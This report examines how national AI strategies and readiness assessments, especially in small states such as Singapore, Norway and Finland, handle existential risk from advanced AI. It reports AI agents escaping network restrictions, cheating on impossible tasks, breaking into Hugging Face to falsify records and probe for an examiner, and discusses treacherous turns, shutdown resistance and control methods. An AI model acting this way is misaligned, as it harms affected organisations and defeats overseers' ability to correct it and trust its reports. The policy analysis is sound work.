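# Existential Risk from Advanced AI in National AI Strategies, and How Small States Have Handled It

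## Existential risk, national AI strategies and why the question reached small states

Existential risk from advanced AI is the risk that AI systems will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. Since 2017, dozens of governments have published national AI strategies. Most focus on adoption, skills and ethics, and few discuss existential risk. For years hardly anyone except specialists remarked on this omission, least of all in small countries, which build almost none of these systems. That changed in 2026, when AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement) from leading American companies broke into other organisations' computers, the heads of some of those companies asked for slower development, and the subject reached the UN Security Council.

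### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, but by 1930 the world's population was larger than before the outbreak. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. There is no historical example, but suppose AI systems came to run most of the world's economy and armed forces, pursued aims that nobody gave them, and could not be overruled by people. If people never regained that power, this would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

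Writers disagree about how much harm counts as catastrophic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word only for harms to roughly a tenth of the world's population, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) accepts several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. The stricter threshold is hard to apply consistently, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* itself lists the 1918 pandemic as a catastrophe, and that killed roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the people then alive.

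The upper boundary, where catastrophic risk becomes existential, matters more to a government. Chin treats existential risk as the extreme end of catastrophic risk, so the same officials might reasonably handle both. But countries usually get better at handling disasters by learning from past ones, improving their flood defences after floods and their air safety rules after crashes. As Grey and Segerie point out, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so a country has to act beforehand.

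### How advanced AI could threaten humanity

Concern centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and above all on loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Developers train a model by rewarding results that look right, rather than by programming its aims directly, and the model can learn to collect the reward in ways they did not want. Researchers call a capable system misaligned when its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its users intend. A UN scientific panel explained in September 2026 how this differs from ordinary error, in a passage that Common Dreams quotes in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Ordinary errors come from a lack of competence, so they become less frequent as systems improve, but if the goal itself is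 bad, better planning and problem-solving can make the behaviour worse.

The argument needs a few more steps to get from a misbehaving program to a threat to humanity. Money, computers and passwords help with almost any goal, and a switched-off system achieves nothing, so a capable system with a bad goal has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. It may also behave well under testing and then change its behavior once it is strong enough to benefit from doing so, which Grey and Segerie call a treacherous turn. If such systems help to build their successors, capability could grow faster than anyone's ability to check it. Critics contest all of these steps. Even Chin, who takes the danger seriously, complains that writers mostly describe extinction in vague and a priori terms and rarely work out how today's systems could lead to it.

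People could deliberately misuse AI to cause great harm even if the AI had no harmful goals of its own. In Chin's pathway for biological weapons, a model has the relevant knowledge, someone uses it to make and release a pathogen, and very many people die. AI increases the number of people who could attempt this. According to Grey and Segerie, one determined person with a capable model might manage what used to take a team of experts, and the same applies to cyberattacks that cripple a country's banks or infrastructure. Most such events would be catastrophic but not existential, since survivors could rebuild. Misuse would become existential if a pathogen left no survivors, or if a regime used AI to make itself impossible to remove, which Grey and Segerie count as existential alongside extinction.

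Humanity could also lose its influence gradually, without any single system misbehaving. Firms and governments hand tasks to AI because it does them better or more cheaply. People lose work and bargaining power, and they get out of practice at running things themselves. Whoever owns the systems gains power that elections and markets no longer check. Grey and Segerie name several of these processes (power concentration, enfeeblement and the lock-in of present values), and Chin separates gradual from sudden loss of control. This would be the hardest danger for a government to notice, because each step would look like successful adoption, which most national AI strategies exist to promote.

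### What a national AI strategy is

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals, responsibilities and usually spending for AI. Canada published the first in 2017. A typical strategy promises money for research, training for workers and students, better access to data and computing power, support for businesses that want to use AI, and AI in public services. It usually has a chapter on ethics or trust, which covers issues such as privacy, bias and transparency. It also names the ministry or agency in charge of each part.

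A government can drop a goal from its AI strategy without breaking any rule, whereas authorities can fine companies that ignore their duties under a law such as the EU's AI Act. A national risk assessment is a separate document in which a government regularly ranks serious threats (floods, epidemics, power failures, sabotage) by likelihood and impact. The officials who write it generally work in civil protection or security, often with little contact with the ministry that wants more firms to use AI. A government whose strategy omits existential risk may therefore have addressed it in another document, possibly a classified one. Anyone carrying out a readiness assessment (a structured review of how prepared a country is to use and govern AI, ending in a score or a list of gaps) has to look beyond the strategy before recording a gap.

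### What makes a state small

There is no official definition of a small state. This report uses a cutoff of ten million people, taken from the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore founded in 1992 for countries with populations below about that size. The group has 108 members, more than half of the UN. Sweden, with between ten and eleven million people, is just over the cutoff. Other cutoffs would also work, since the choice is a convention. The World Bank and the Commonwealth generally use 1.5 million, which would keep Malta and Estonia but exclude Singapore, New Zealand, Norway and Ireland.

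Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose AI models, and the two countries hold 75 and 15 per cent, respectively, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to UN panel figures in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). All other countries, large and small, share the remaining 10 per cent. A small state therefore has no frontier developer on its territory to regulate, and little computing capacity of its own for studying frontier models.

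A small state is also short of specialists. Independent evaluation, in which someone other than the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, requires experts whom the companies are competing to hire. Only a few governments have set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, in The Citizen, quotes the same UN panel's finding that most countries "lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable 'frontier' models". Large poor countries have this problem too, but a small rich country cannot solve it with money alone, because a population of one or five million contains only so many experts.

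### How strong the evidence is in late 2026

The best-documented case of misaligned behaviour outside a laboratory comes from OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, according to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*. The agents worked out the answers by cheating, and about 1,200 of them then broke into Hugging Face to falsify the record and find out how an examiner, who did not in fact exist, might catch them. A minority of agents refused to take part.

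Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose software had attacked it, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The immediate damage was limited, and people stopped the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the incident the most severe activity of this kind the company has identified from its models.

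In a brief of 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, considered what such an episode means for the survival of humanity. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel partly blames neglected basic cybersecurity. It is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date. The incident is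 good evidence that the early steps towards an existential catastrophe can occur, but it provides almost no evidence about the last ones.

Sceptics interpret the same facts differently. The essay in Social Europe argues that the agents had no goals of their own, that they broke containment to carry out their assigned task more perfectly, and that the people who set the task are responsible. The UN panel counts the cheating and concealment as a goal that developers had not assigned. Much of the disagreement is over whether a method that a system finds by itself should be called a goal. The answer affects who is to blame, but it matters less for control, because a system that breaks into other people's computers to do its task needs to be stopped either way.

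A second body of evidence concerns how dangerous the present models are, and the most useful source is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the training, and judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

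An assurance of safety based on models' limited capability holds only while that capability stays limited. METR had much wider access in November, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. Members of the team disagreed on some points, and the more detailed estimates were redacted.

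The broadest survey of the science is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and many governments support. Its second edition, published in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant ones. Asked that month what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to agents that work for long periods, hold credentials and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The first edition, from 2025, reported that experts disagreed about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because of its severity, according to the passage reproduced in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI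 Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Experts still disagree after the events of 2026. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the most worried, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, as the Hindustan Times reported in *'Significant loss of control'*. He added that these events had so far been confined to cyberspace.

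### From specialist worry to ordinary politics

The Hugging Face break-in was the first in a series of disclosures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI made similar calls, and OpenAI warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer", as The Indian Express reported in *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*. These rivals seldom agree on regulation, and many people wondered why they did now, particularly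 as Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Warnings from staff are harder to attribute to commercial motives. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a public letter about global crises and the difficulty of acting on one's values under pressure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned too, writing in his statement that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He was criticising their culture, and that criticism does not depend on believing that AI could cause extinction.

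AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in late September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Even if every larger country mentioned it, around forty of those speeches must have come from members of the Forum of Small States. On 21 September, the leaders of two small states, Norway and Finland, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the September 2026 Call), which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed, as the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The same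 day, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

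## What AI readiness assessments ask about existential risk

If a country's AI strategy doesn't mention existential risk, an assessor will record this as a gap only if the assessment's reference standard includes the subject. The reference standard is a list of things that a well-prepared country should have. After choosing one, the assessor gathers evidence about the country, such as laws, budgets, interviews and questionnaire answers, and compares it with the list. Wherever the country lacks something on the list, the assessor records a gap and recommends a way to fill it.

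UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), a questionnaire that the UN's education, science and culture agency uses with governments, includes an item on whether the national AI strategy has a budget. If a strategy promises a research centre but sets aside no money for it, the assessor records the missing budget and recommends one. The same strategy omits many other subjects, but the assessor doesn't record those omissions as gaps because the questionnaire has no items for them.

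Much of a country's result therefore depends on which standard the assessment uses. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), for example, measures whether countries are prepared for the possibility that AI systems can feel and might deserve moral consideration, and notes that none of the main existing instruments covers this. Someone concerned about any other neglected issue could build a similar index and find most countries unprepared. The concern may still be justified, but a finding of "no plan for existential risk" matters only to the extent that there are good reasons to expect a country to have one.

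### The Global Index for AI Safety

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, February 2025) does assess existential risk. Its lead author, Yi Zeng, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Chinese public research programmes paid for the work. The index scores 40 countries on 12 dimensions in six pillars. Five pillars cover cybersecurity and recorded AI incidents, national safety institutes, laws and technical frameworks, research output, and participation in international declarations and meetings. The sixth, "Existential Safety Preemption", covers planning by governments and companies to prevent an existential catastrophe.

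The index marks such planning as absent for all 40 governments, but their overall scores range from 76.0 for the United States to 15.8 for Peru, with small states spread over most of that range. The last column of the table shows how many of ten declarations, summits and expert dialogues from 2023 and 2024 the index credits to each country.

| Country | Overall score (out of 100) | Rank (of 40) | International activities credited (of 10) |
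|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 65.1 | 6 | 8 |
| New Zealand | 25.9 | 21 | 1 |
| Norway | 22.8 | 28 | 1 |
| Ireland | 22.4 | 29 | 3 |
| Finland | 20.0 | 34 | 1 |
| Denmark | 19.1 | 37 | 0 |

Singapore leads because of its scores on the other pillars. It has a safety institute, a cybersecurity law and a framework for testing AI products, and 9.1 per cent of its AI papers concern safety, the highest share in the index. It scores the same as Denmark and Peru on government planning for existential risk. Singapore's 65.1 is therefore not evidence that it is ready for the worst outcomes, nor is Finland's 20.0 evidence that it has been unusually neglectful.

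Norway and Finland each earned their single credit in the international column from the Statement on AI Risk, one sentence from 2023 that calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Individuals signed it, many of them scientists and company executives, so the credit depends on who happens to work in the two countries. Scores of this kind also go out of date quickly. Nineteen months after the index came out, the leaders of both countries launched the September 2026 Call.

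The sixth pillar has two parts. Government planning counts for 60 per cent and company grades for 40 per cent:

pillar score = 0.6 × government planning + 0.4 × company grades

The grades come from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In 2024 it graded six companies on their strategies for existential safety. Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and OpenAI a D-, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI each got an F. Every country scored zero on the government part of the pillar, so the pillar scores of the United States, the United Kingdom and China, the only countries with a graded company, come entirely from these grades.

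Zeng and colleagues do not explain how they score the other 37 countries, which have no company grade. A missing grade might count as zero, in which case a country without a frontier developer could never score more than 60 in this pillar, however good its government's plans were. Or the missing 40 per cent might be added to the government part's weight, which would let the country reach 100. The choice made no difference in February 2025, because both methods gave zero, but it would matter as soon as a small government wrote a plan. The first method would be strange, because it would permanently penalise New Zealand for not being home to a company whose products might get out of control.

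The second method also has a problem, because it can lower a government's score for reasons unrelated to its policies. The institute's July 2026 edition covers nine companies, including the French developer Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). France's score could therefore fall, even if its government had a good plan, simply because reviewers had started grading a French company. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish. Seven outside reviewers worked mainly from public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. The governments of small states such as New Zealand and Norway have very little influence over which companies are graded, what those companies disclose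 or how they handle safety.

A more serious omission is that the index has no criteria for what counts as government planning. By February 2025 the British government had hosted the first AI Safety Summit and set up an institute to test frontier models, but the index still counted its planning as absent. Presumably only a dedicated strategy would qualify. Zeng and colleagues also do not explain how the six pillars combine into the overall score. If the pillars count equally, a perfect government plan would add ten points (60 per cent of one sixth of 100), which would lift Norway from 28th place to 13th.

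The main text and appendix are also inconsistent about two small states. The main text includes New Zealand, but not Singapore, among nine countries with both safety-related laws and technical frameworks. The appendix lists both for Singapore but no law for New Zealand. The appendix also gives a total of nine countries, so the main text probably names New Zealand where it should name Singapore, but it is unclear which version was used for the scores.

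The 40 identical marks show only that a team looking for government strategies on existential risk in early 2025 found none in 40 countries. This could mean that the governments had failed at something important, or that none of them had accepted the standard. The index cannot distinguish between these explanations without at least one higher-scoring country for comparison.

### Questionnaires that small countries use

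A small government is more likely to be asked about existential risk, if it is asked at all, in a questionnaire from an international organisation. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) observes that some of these questionnaires emphasise innovation and investment, while others assess ethics, governance or the workforce.

UNESCO takes its standard from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021. Its detailed questionnaire covers law, society, science and education, the economy and infrastructure. Assessors have to find out, for example, how many Kaggle grandmasters (top-ranked competitors in online data-science contests) the country has per head and how many kilometres away the nearest data centre is. The questionnaire has no question on catastrophe, loss of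 control or emergency planning. The closest one concerns "monitoring, redress, and remedy mechanisms against harms caused by AI systems", with a follow-up on whether regulators or courts can demand information about how a system works. Redress is useful to someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit, but it comes after the harm and requires a working court and a living claimant, which an existential catastrophe might not leave.

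A country report could still raise existential risk, because UNESCO asks an open question about the country's most important challenges for AI policy and encourages national teams to add details that the form does not request. But the team it suggests makes this less likely. It includes officials responsible for digital affairs, education and research, together with academics, businesses and civil society, but nobody from civil protection or security, where officials usually write the national risk assessment.

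The UN Development Programme (UNDP) offers governments an *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment*. Its three pillars cover government as an enabler of AI, government as a user of AI, and ethics. UNDP has assessed Montenegro, which has little more than 600,000 people. By July 2026 it had completed 26 of these assessments and had ten more under way, according to UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). UNDP's public description of the assessment does not mention catastrophe, loss of control or emergency planning. The nearest item is a reference to mechanisms for "accountability, inclusivity, safety and transparency in AI deployment". This refers to systems that somebody in the country has decided to use, so it would not obviously cover a foreign AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers.

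UNDP has since moved somewhat closer to the subject. It now argues that readiness means something different once AI is arriving through procurement, vendor platforms and infrastructure, and that an assessment should identify where risks and dependencies are building up. Dependence on systems that a country cannot replace or inspect is one way people could gradually lose influence. However, UNDP focuses on steering adoption towards public value and development, and it does not connect dependence with existential risk.

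The most recent questionnaire is the AI Policy Toolkit from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its worksheet, dated 1 June 2026, contains about 85 questions that governments answer themselves, choosing between "No / Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" and "Yes / Implemented". None of the questions concerns catastrophe or loss of control. The three that come fairly close cover safeguards for AI agents, national requirements or frameworks for reporting or responding to AI incidents, and ways of finding and handling AI systems that "may pose national security risks", with a focus on essential infrastructure and public services.

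A government could truthfully answer yes to all three questions if it had a guideline on office software agents, an incident hotline and a cybersecurity rule for its power grid. None of these would help much if an AI system was acting against everyone's instructions and nobody could switch it off. Still, the questions concern the right officials and the right kind of event, and the OECD would only have to extend them a little. It wrote the worksheet shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, which may explain the gap.

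Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which covers 188 countries. *The Sentience Readiness Index* describes it as a measure of governments' capacity to implement AI, and groups it with instruments that assume AI is a tool for people to govern. If that description is right, loss of control would fit poorly in the index, because the concern is that AI would stop behaving like a tool. The description is too brief to rule out an individual indicator on safety.

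In the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European organisation of state audit offices, twelve offices examined their governments' preparedness for AI between May 2024 and December 2025. At least seven work in small states: Albania, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Slovakia and Switzerland. The auditors chose nine topics by vote and expanded them into 92 questions on matters such as budgets, computing capacity, data sharing and staff training. None of the questions is about catastrophe, loss of control or emergency planning. The closest is about the "main information security risks" in governments' own AI projects and what officials do to reduce them. Crisis preparedness appears in the findings as a benefit of AI. A quarter of the governments that described their productivity gains mentioned better alerts and preparation for crises.

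Audit offices usually hold a government to its own promises and to standards it has accepted, and this audit relies heavily on national strategies and the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI. If a strategy leaves out existential risk, the audit of it will tend to leave it out too. Three of the 92 questions concern the country's position in international indices, and one of them is whether the government has made a better ranking an official goal. Oxford Insights presented its index at one of the auditors' meetings, and UNDP advertises its assessment partly as a way for countries to improve their standing in the same index. A topic missing from a well-known ranking can therefore easily be left out of the aid project, the strategy and the audit as well.

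### A checklist that includes emergency plans

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published a broader assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. It covers 24 countries, of which only Singapore is clearly small. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public sources, with a cut-off at the end of August 2026, and grouped the answers into 22 indicators, each with five tiers. They did not calculate overall scores or rank the countries.

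Catastrophic and existential risks are one of the five kinds of risk in the report, but none of its 130 questions is about whether the government has a strategy for them. One question is about whether a national AI strategy exists, and a strategy that ignores these risks would satisfy it. The researchers replaced Zeng's earlier pillar with checks for measures that a plan against existential risk would need: safety research, adversarial testing of models, controls on deployment, independent verification, and exchange of warnings with other countries.

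Several questions deal directly with emergencies: whether an emergency plan or response procedure covers AI, whether officials have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and whether there are arrangements to suspend or withdraw a system, restore an earlier version or have people take over. These questions concern AI incidents in general, so a plan for deepfakes on election day could count. But they are much closer to loss of control than anything in the UNESCO or OECD forms.

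The answers also vary between countries, which makes them more useful to an assessor than finding the same gap in forty countries. About 40 per cent of the 24 countries have what the World Internet Conference calls relatively stable arrangements for responding to incidents and learning from them. To qualify, a country needs a plan that covers AI, a record of an exercise or a real incident, and some provision for coordination, recovery or later review. Seven of the 24 have such arrangements for cross-border warnings and joint exercises, and five have them for controlling deployment. To meet the deployment indicator, an authority must have started to suspend, withdraw or restrict a system since 2024.

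A country without a frontier developer would find some questions on such a checklist hard to satisfy, because they require domestic organisations to have published safety tests or descriptions of access controls for their models. Any government that can run an exercise could satisfy others. EU membership would help, since the researchers credited France, Germany and Italy with EU regulations that apply directly, and Malta or Estonia could expect the same treatment. The researchers recorded "No" whenever they found no evidence in their listed sources, and they warn that a country may have arrangements they failed to locate. This caveat matters especially for security planning, much of which governments keep secret.

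### Grounds for recording the omission

If the usual questionnaires have no item on existential risk, an assessor who wants to flag its absence needs another standard. International statements that the government has endorsed are a good place to start. Singapore and Ireland signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledges that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Singapore and New Zealand supported the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, which discusses models that might evade human oversight. The assessor can ask what the government did about these risks afterwards, and the government cannot easily dismiss as foreign a concern it has endorsed.

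This argument is limited because neither text obliges a state to put anything into its national strategy, and both describe something closer to catastrophic risk than to human extinction. An assessor could fairly conclude that the government has acknowledged a severe risk but has not made public who is responsible for it. Some states also signed neither text. Denmark is not in the index's list of ten international activities, so an assessor there would have to cite the EU's signature at Bletchley or look for another basis.

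An assessor can take a standard from the national risk assessment. That document may well include events the country's officials have never had to deal with, such as a severe solar storm or a nuclear accident abroad. The assessor can work out how likely and how harmful an event has to be to get an entry, and then ask whether loss of control over AI meets the same test. If it does, the government should include it or explain why not. Low probability is a poor reason to leave it out if the document already includes equally unlikely threats.

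The second step is the weak point because there is no agreed figure for the probability of losing control, and the UN panel did not offer one in September 2026. If an assessor simply picks one expert's estimate, the risk will enter the assessment if that expert is worried and be left out if the expert is sceptical. The World Internet Conference avoids this problem by sorting risks by urgency and potential consequences, without numerical thresholds. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse and there is little time to intervene, it advises assessing systems before deployment and preparing to take them over or shut them down. This approach is workable, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever sorts the risks.

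Scientific reports are a third source, and governments have paid for or endorsed several of them. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's brief both cover loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research priority, in the same chapter as ordinary system evaluations. An assessor can reasonably expect a strategy from late 2026 to take some account of this literature.

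However, calling a topic a research priority implies that the research has yet to be done. The World Internet Conference says the evidence on catastrophic and existential risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments, with limited real-world exposure, and it treats the risks' triggering conditions and likelihood as uncertain. This evidence supports recommending that the government form a view and keep it up to date, but it is a much weaker basis for telling a country of two million people to build a particular institution.

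Comparison with peers is probably the argument that ministers find most persuasive, but in February 2025 it favoured inaction. If all 40 governments were absent, a minister in Copenhagen could say that Denmark was no different from the rest. The 2026 checklist offers better comparisons for emergency plans and exercises, but its only clearly small state is Singapore, which has far more AI expertise than most. Norway and Finland have also become possible peers since they launched the September 2026 Call, but that was diplomacy, and another small state could match it without changing its domestic strategy.

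The state's own declarations and risk-assessment practice seem the strongest of these grounds, because they hold a government to standards it chose for itself. This matters in practice because UNDP carries out its assessments in response to government demand, and UNESCO advises its teams to secure and keep high-level political support. A government can easily ignore a finding that looks like the assessor's private worry.

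An assessor can record that a strategy does not mention existential risk, and anyone can check this against the document. Concluding that the country is unprepared takes far more evidence, and none of the instruments described here collects enough.

### Documents and capacity

Critics often complain that readiness indices reward documents over capacity. Publishing a strategy costs much less than training people, buying equipment and practising, but an outsider researching online can see only the strategy. For example, the *Global Index for AI Safety* ranks Argentina 13th, ahead of Italy and Switzerland, although it credits the country with none of the ten international activities and no safety law or framework. It does list a national safety institution for Argentina, but the government announced that unit as a new tool against cybercrime. The index also lists two bills among national laws,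 one Canadian and one South African from 2017. The technical framework it lists for New Zealand is a user guide for assessing the impact of algorithms.

An assessor who relies on a government's own list of AI systems can also overestimate how much AI it uses. In Estonia, which has one of the most digital governments in Europe, the justice and digital ministry keeps a public list of more than 130 public-sector AI solutions. The National Audit Office, whose findings EUROSAI reprints, surveyed 58 public bodies and got answers from 48. These had created about 30 solutions, most of them still in testing, and specialists doubted that many of the systems on the ministry's list were AI. The two figures do not cover exactly the same organisations, but the difference is large.

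Existential risk makes the problem worse. If the sixth pillar counts as much as the others, a government could gain up to ten points from a well-written document that two or three officials could produce in a few months. This is probably one of the easiest ways for a small state to improve its ranking, and no event would test the document.

Documents are useful because they make it possible to hold somebody responsible. EUROSAI found that strategies turn into action more effectively where they have clear ownership and coordination between ministries, and it is hard to ask an official about a duty that nobody wrote down. Documents also matter because an assessor cannot judge capacity from past performance when the event has never happened. Exercises are the nearest available evidence, and they need a written plan to rehearse.

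Better questions would also improve these assessments. The World Internet Conference distinguishes adopting a rule from implementing it, and requires records of enforcement, incident response or exercises as evidence of implementation. This is an improvement, but the researchers still depended on what governments publish, so a country that holds its exercises in secret would look worse than one that publicises a half-day workshop. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework is a more ambitious attempt to examine how well a society could cope with advanced AI.

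Qualified people are the capacity that small states are most likely to lack. Every government that answered the auditors' question about AI experts in industry reported a shortage, and 78 per cent reported a shortage of researchers. Only 60 per cent said they were directing their own staff to further training in AI. If a strategy promised a national team to test frontier models and advise ministers in an emergency, the country's score on an index that counts institutions would rise as soon as the team was announced, even if the country had only a few people qualified to join and all of them already worked elsewhere.

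## Singapore: safety research and testing alongside voluntary rules

Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, does more about AI safety than its national AI strategy suggests. It has an institute that tests AI systems, and it hosts meetings where American and Chinese researchers agree on which safety problems to study. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the September 2026 Call. The strategy mentions existential risk once, in half a sentence, and the 2026 update leaves it out.

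### Existential risk in the strategy and its update

*Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (Government of Singapore, 2023) came out in December 2023, a month after the first AI Safety Summit. It contains fifteen actions for the next three to five years, including raising the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 and securing more computing power. In the chapter on trust, the government describes potential risks ranging from concerns about model quality and fair use to "fears around the loss of control and existential risks". It adds that Singapore "remains open to engaging with all perspectives", so that it can understand the risks better and decide which are most urgent.

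The government then names two priorities "for a start". One is reliable models, which should not give biased or wrong answers and should reflect suitable human and cultural values. The other is preventing misuse, such as scams, cyberattacks and disinformation. On existential risk itself, the strategy commits Singapore only to listening, and none of its fifteen actions deals specifically with loss of control or extinction. The nearest is a promise to work with partners on research, "particularly around alignment and evaluations", which could help with loss of control. The government also wants countries to cooperate so that AI does not create "strategic risks and instability", but it doesn't describe them.

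The Government of Singapore's *NAIS update*, published on 20 May 2026, does not mention existential risk, catastrophic risk or loss of control. Its chapter on trust covers sector-specific rules, testing, scams and online harms. The government acknowledges that more autonomous systems have made governance harder and promises to invest in safety and security research. It has committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030, but gives no separate figure for safety. The update came out two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it doesn't show whether the break-in has changed the government's views.

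The update also describes the National AI Council, which the government set up in February 2026 with Wong as chair. The council's stated job is to build AI capabilities, speed up adoption and make Singapore a leading hub. It oversees national missions in manufacturing, finance, connectivity and healthcare, which together produce about 40 per cent of the country's GDP. In October Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, told Parliament that the council also sets the direction on AI risks. A council under the prime minister could make several ministries share responsibility for an extreme risk, which a digital ministry would find difficult on its own, but the update does not give the council this task.

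### The Singapore Consensus

The fullest treatment of loss of control to come out of Singapore is in a research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). More than 100 researchers, company employees and officials from 11 countries met there on 26 April 2025 to agree on the priorities. A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had prepared a draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the British safety institute. Participants commented on the draft, and the organisers revised it several times. Everyone contributed as an individual, so the document does not bind any company or government. It does not cover policy research.

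The agenda has three areas. Risk assessment means measuring what a system can do, how it tends to behave and how much harm could follow. Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it accordingly and checking the result. Control covers monitoring the system in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

On the likelihood of loss of control, Song and colleagues repeat the International AI Safety Report's finding that experts disagree. They nevertheless devote a section to systems that might deliberately work against attempts to control them, and propose several lines of research:

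- **Scalable oversight** would let weaker systems supervise stronger ones, for example by having two strong systems debate each other. The contributors concede that this might not work for superhuman systems.
- **Corrigibility** means building a system that lets an authorised person change its goals or shut it down. This is hard in theory, because a system that pursues a goal may have an incentive to prevent the change.
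- **Containment** would keep a risky system within a secure environment, which gets harder as agents gain access to the internet.
- **Non-agentic guardrails** are AI systems that don't act themselves. They would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action breaks a safety rule, and block it if necessary.

The contributors also recommend estimating how likely a combination of such controls is to succeed. They are cautious about relying on people alone, citing Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller generally needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls. If that applies here, people's limited attention and speed restrict which systems they can supervise, however good the procedures are.

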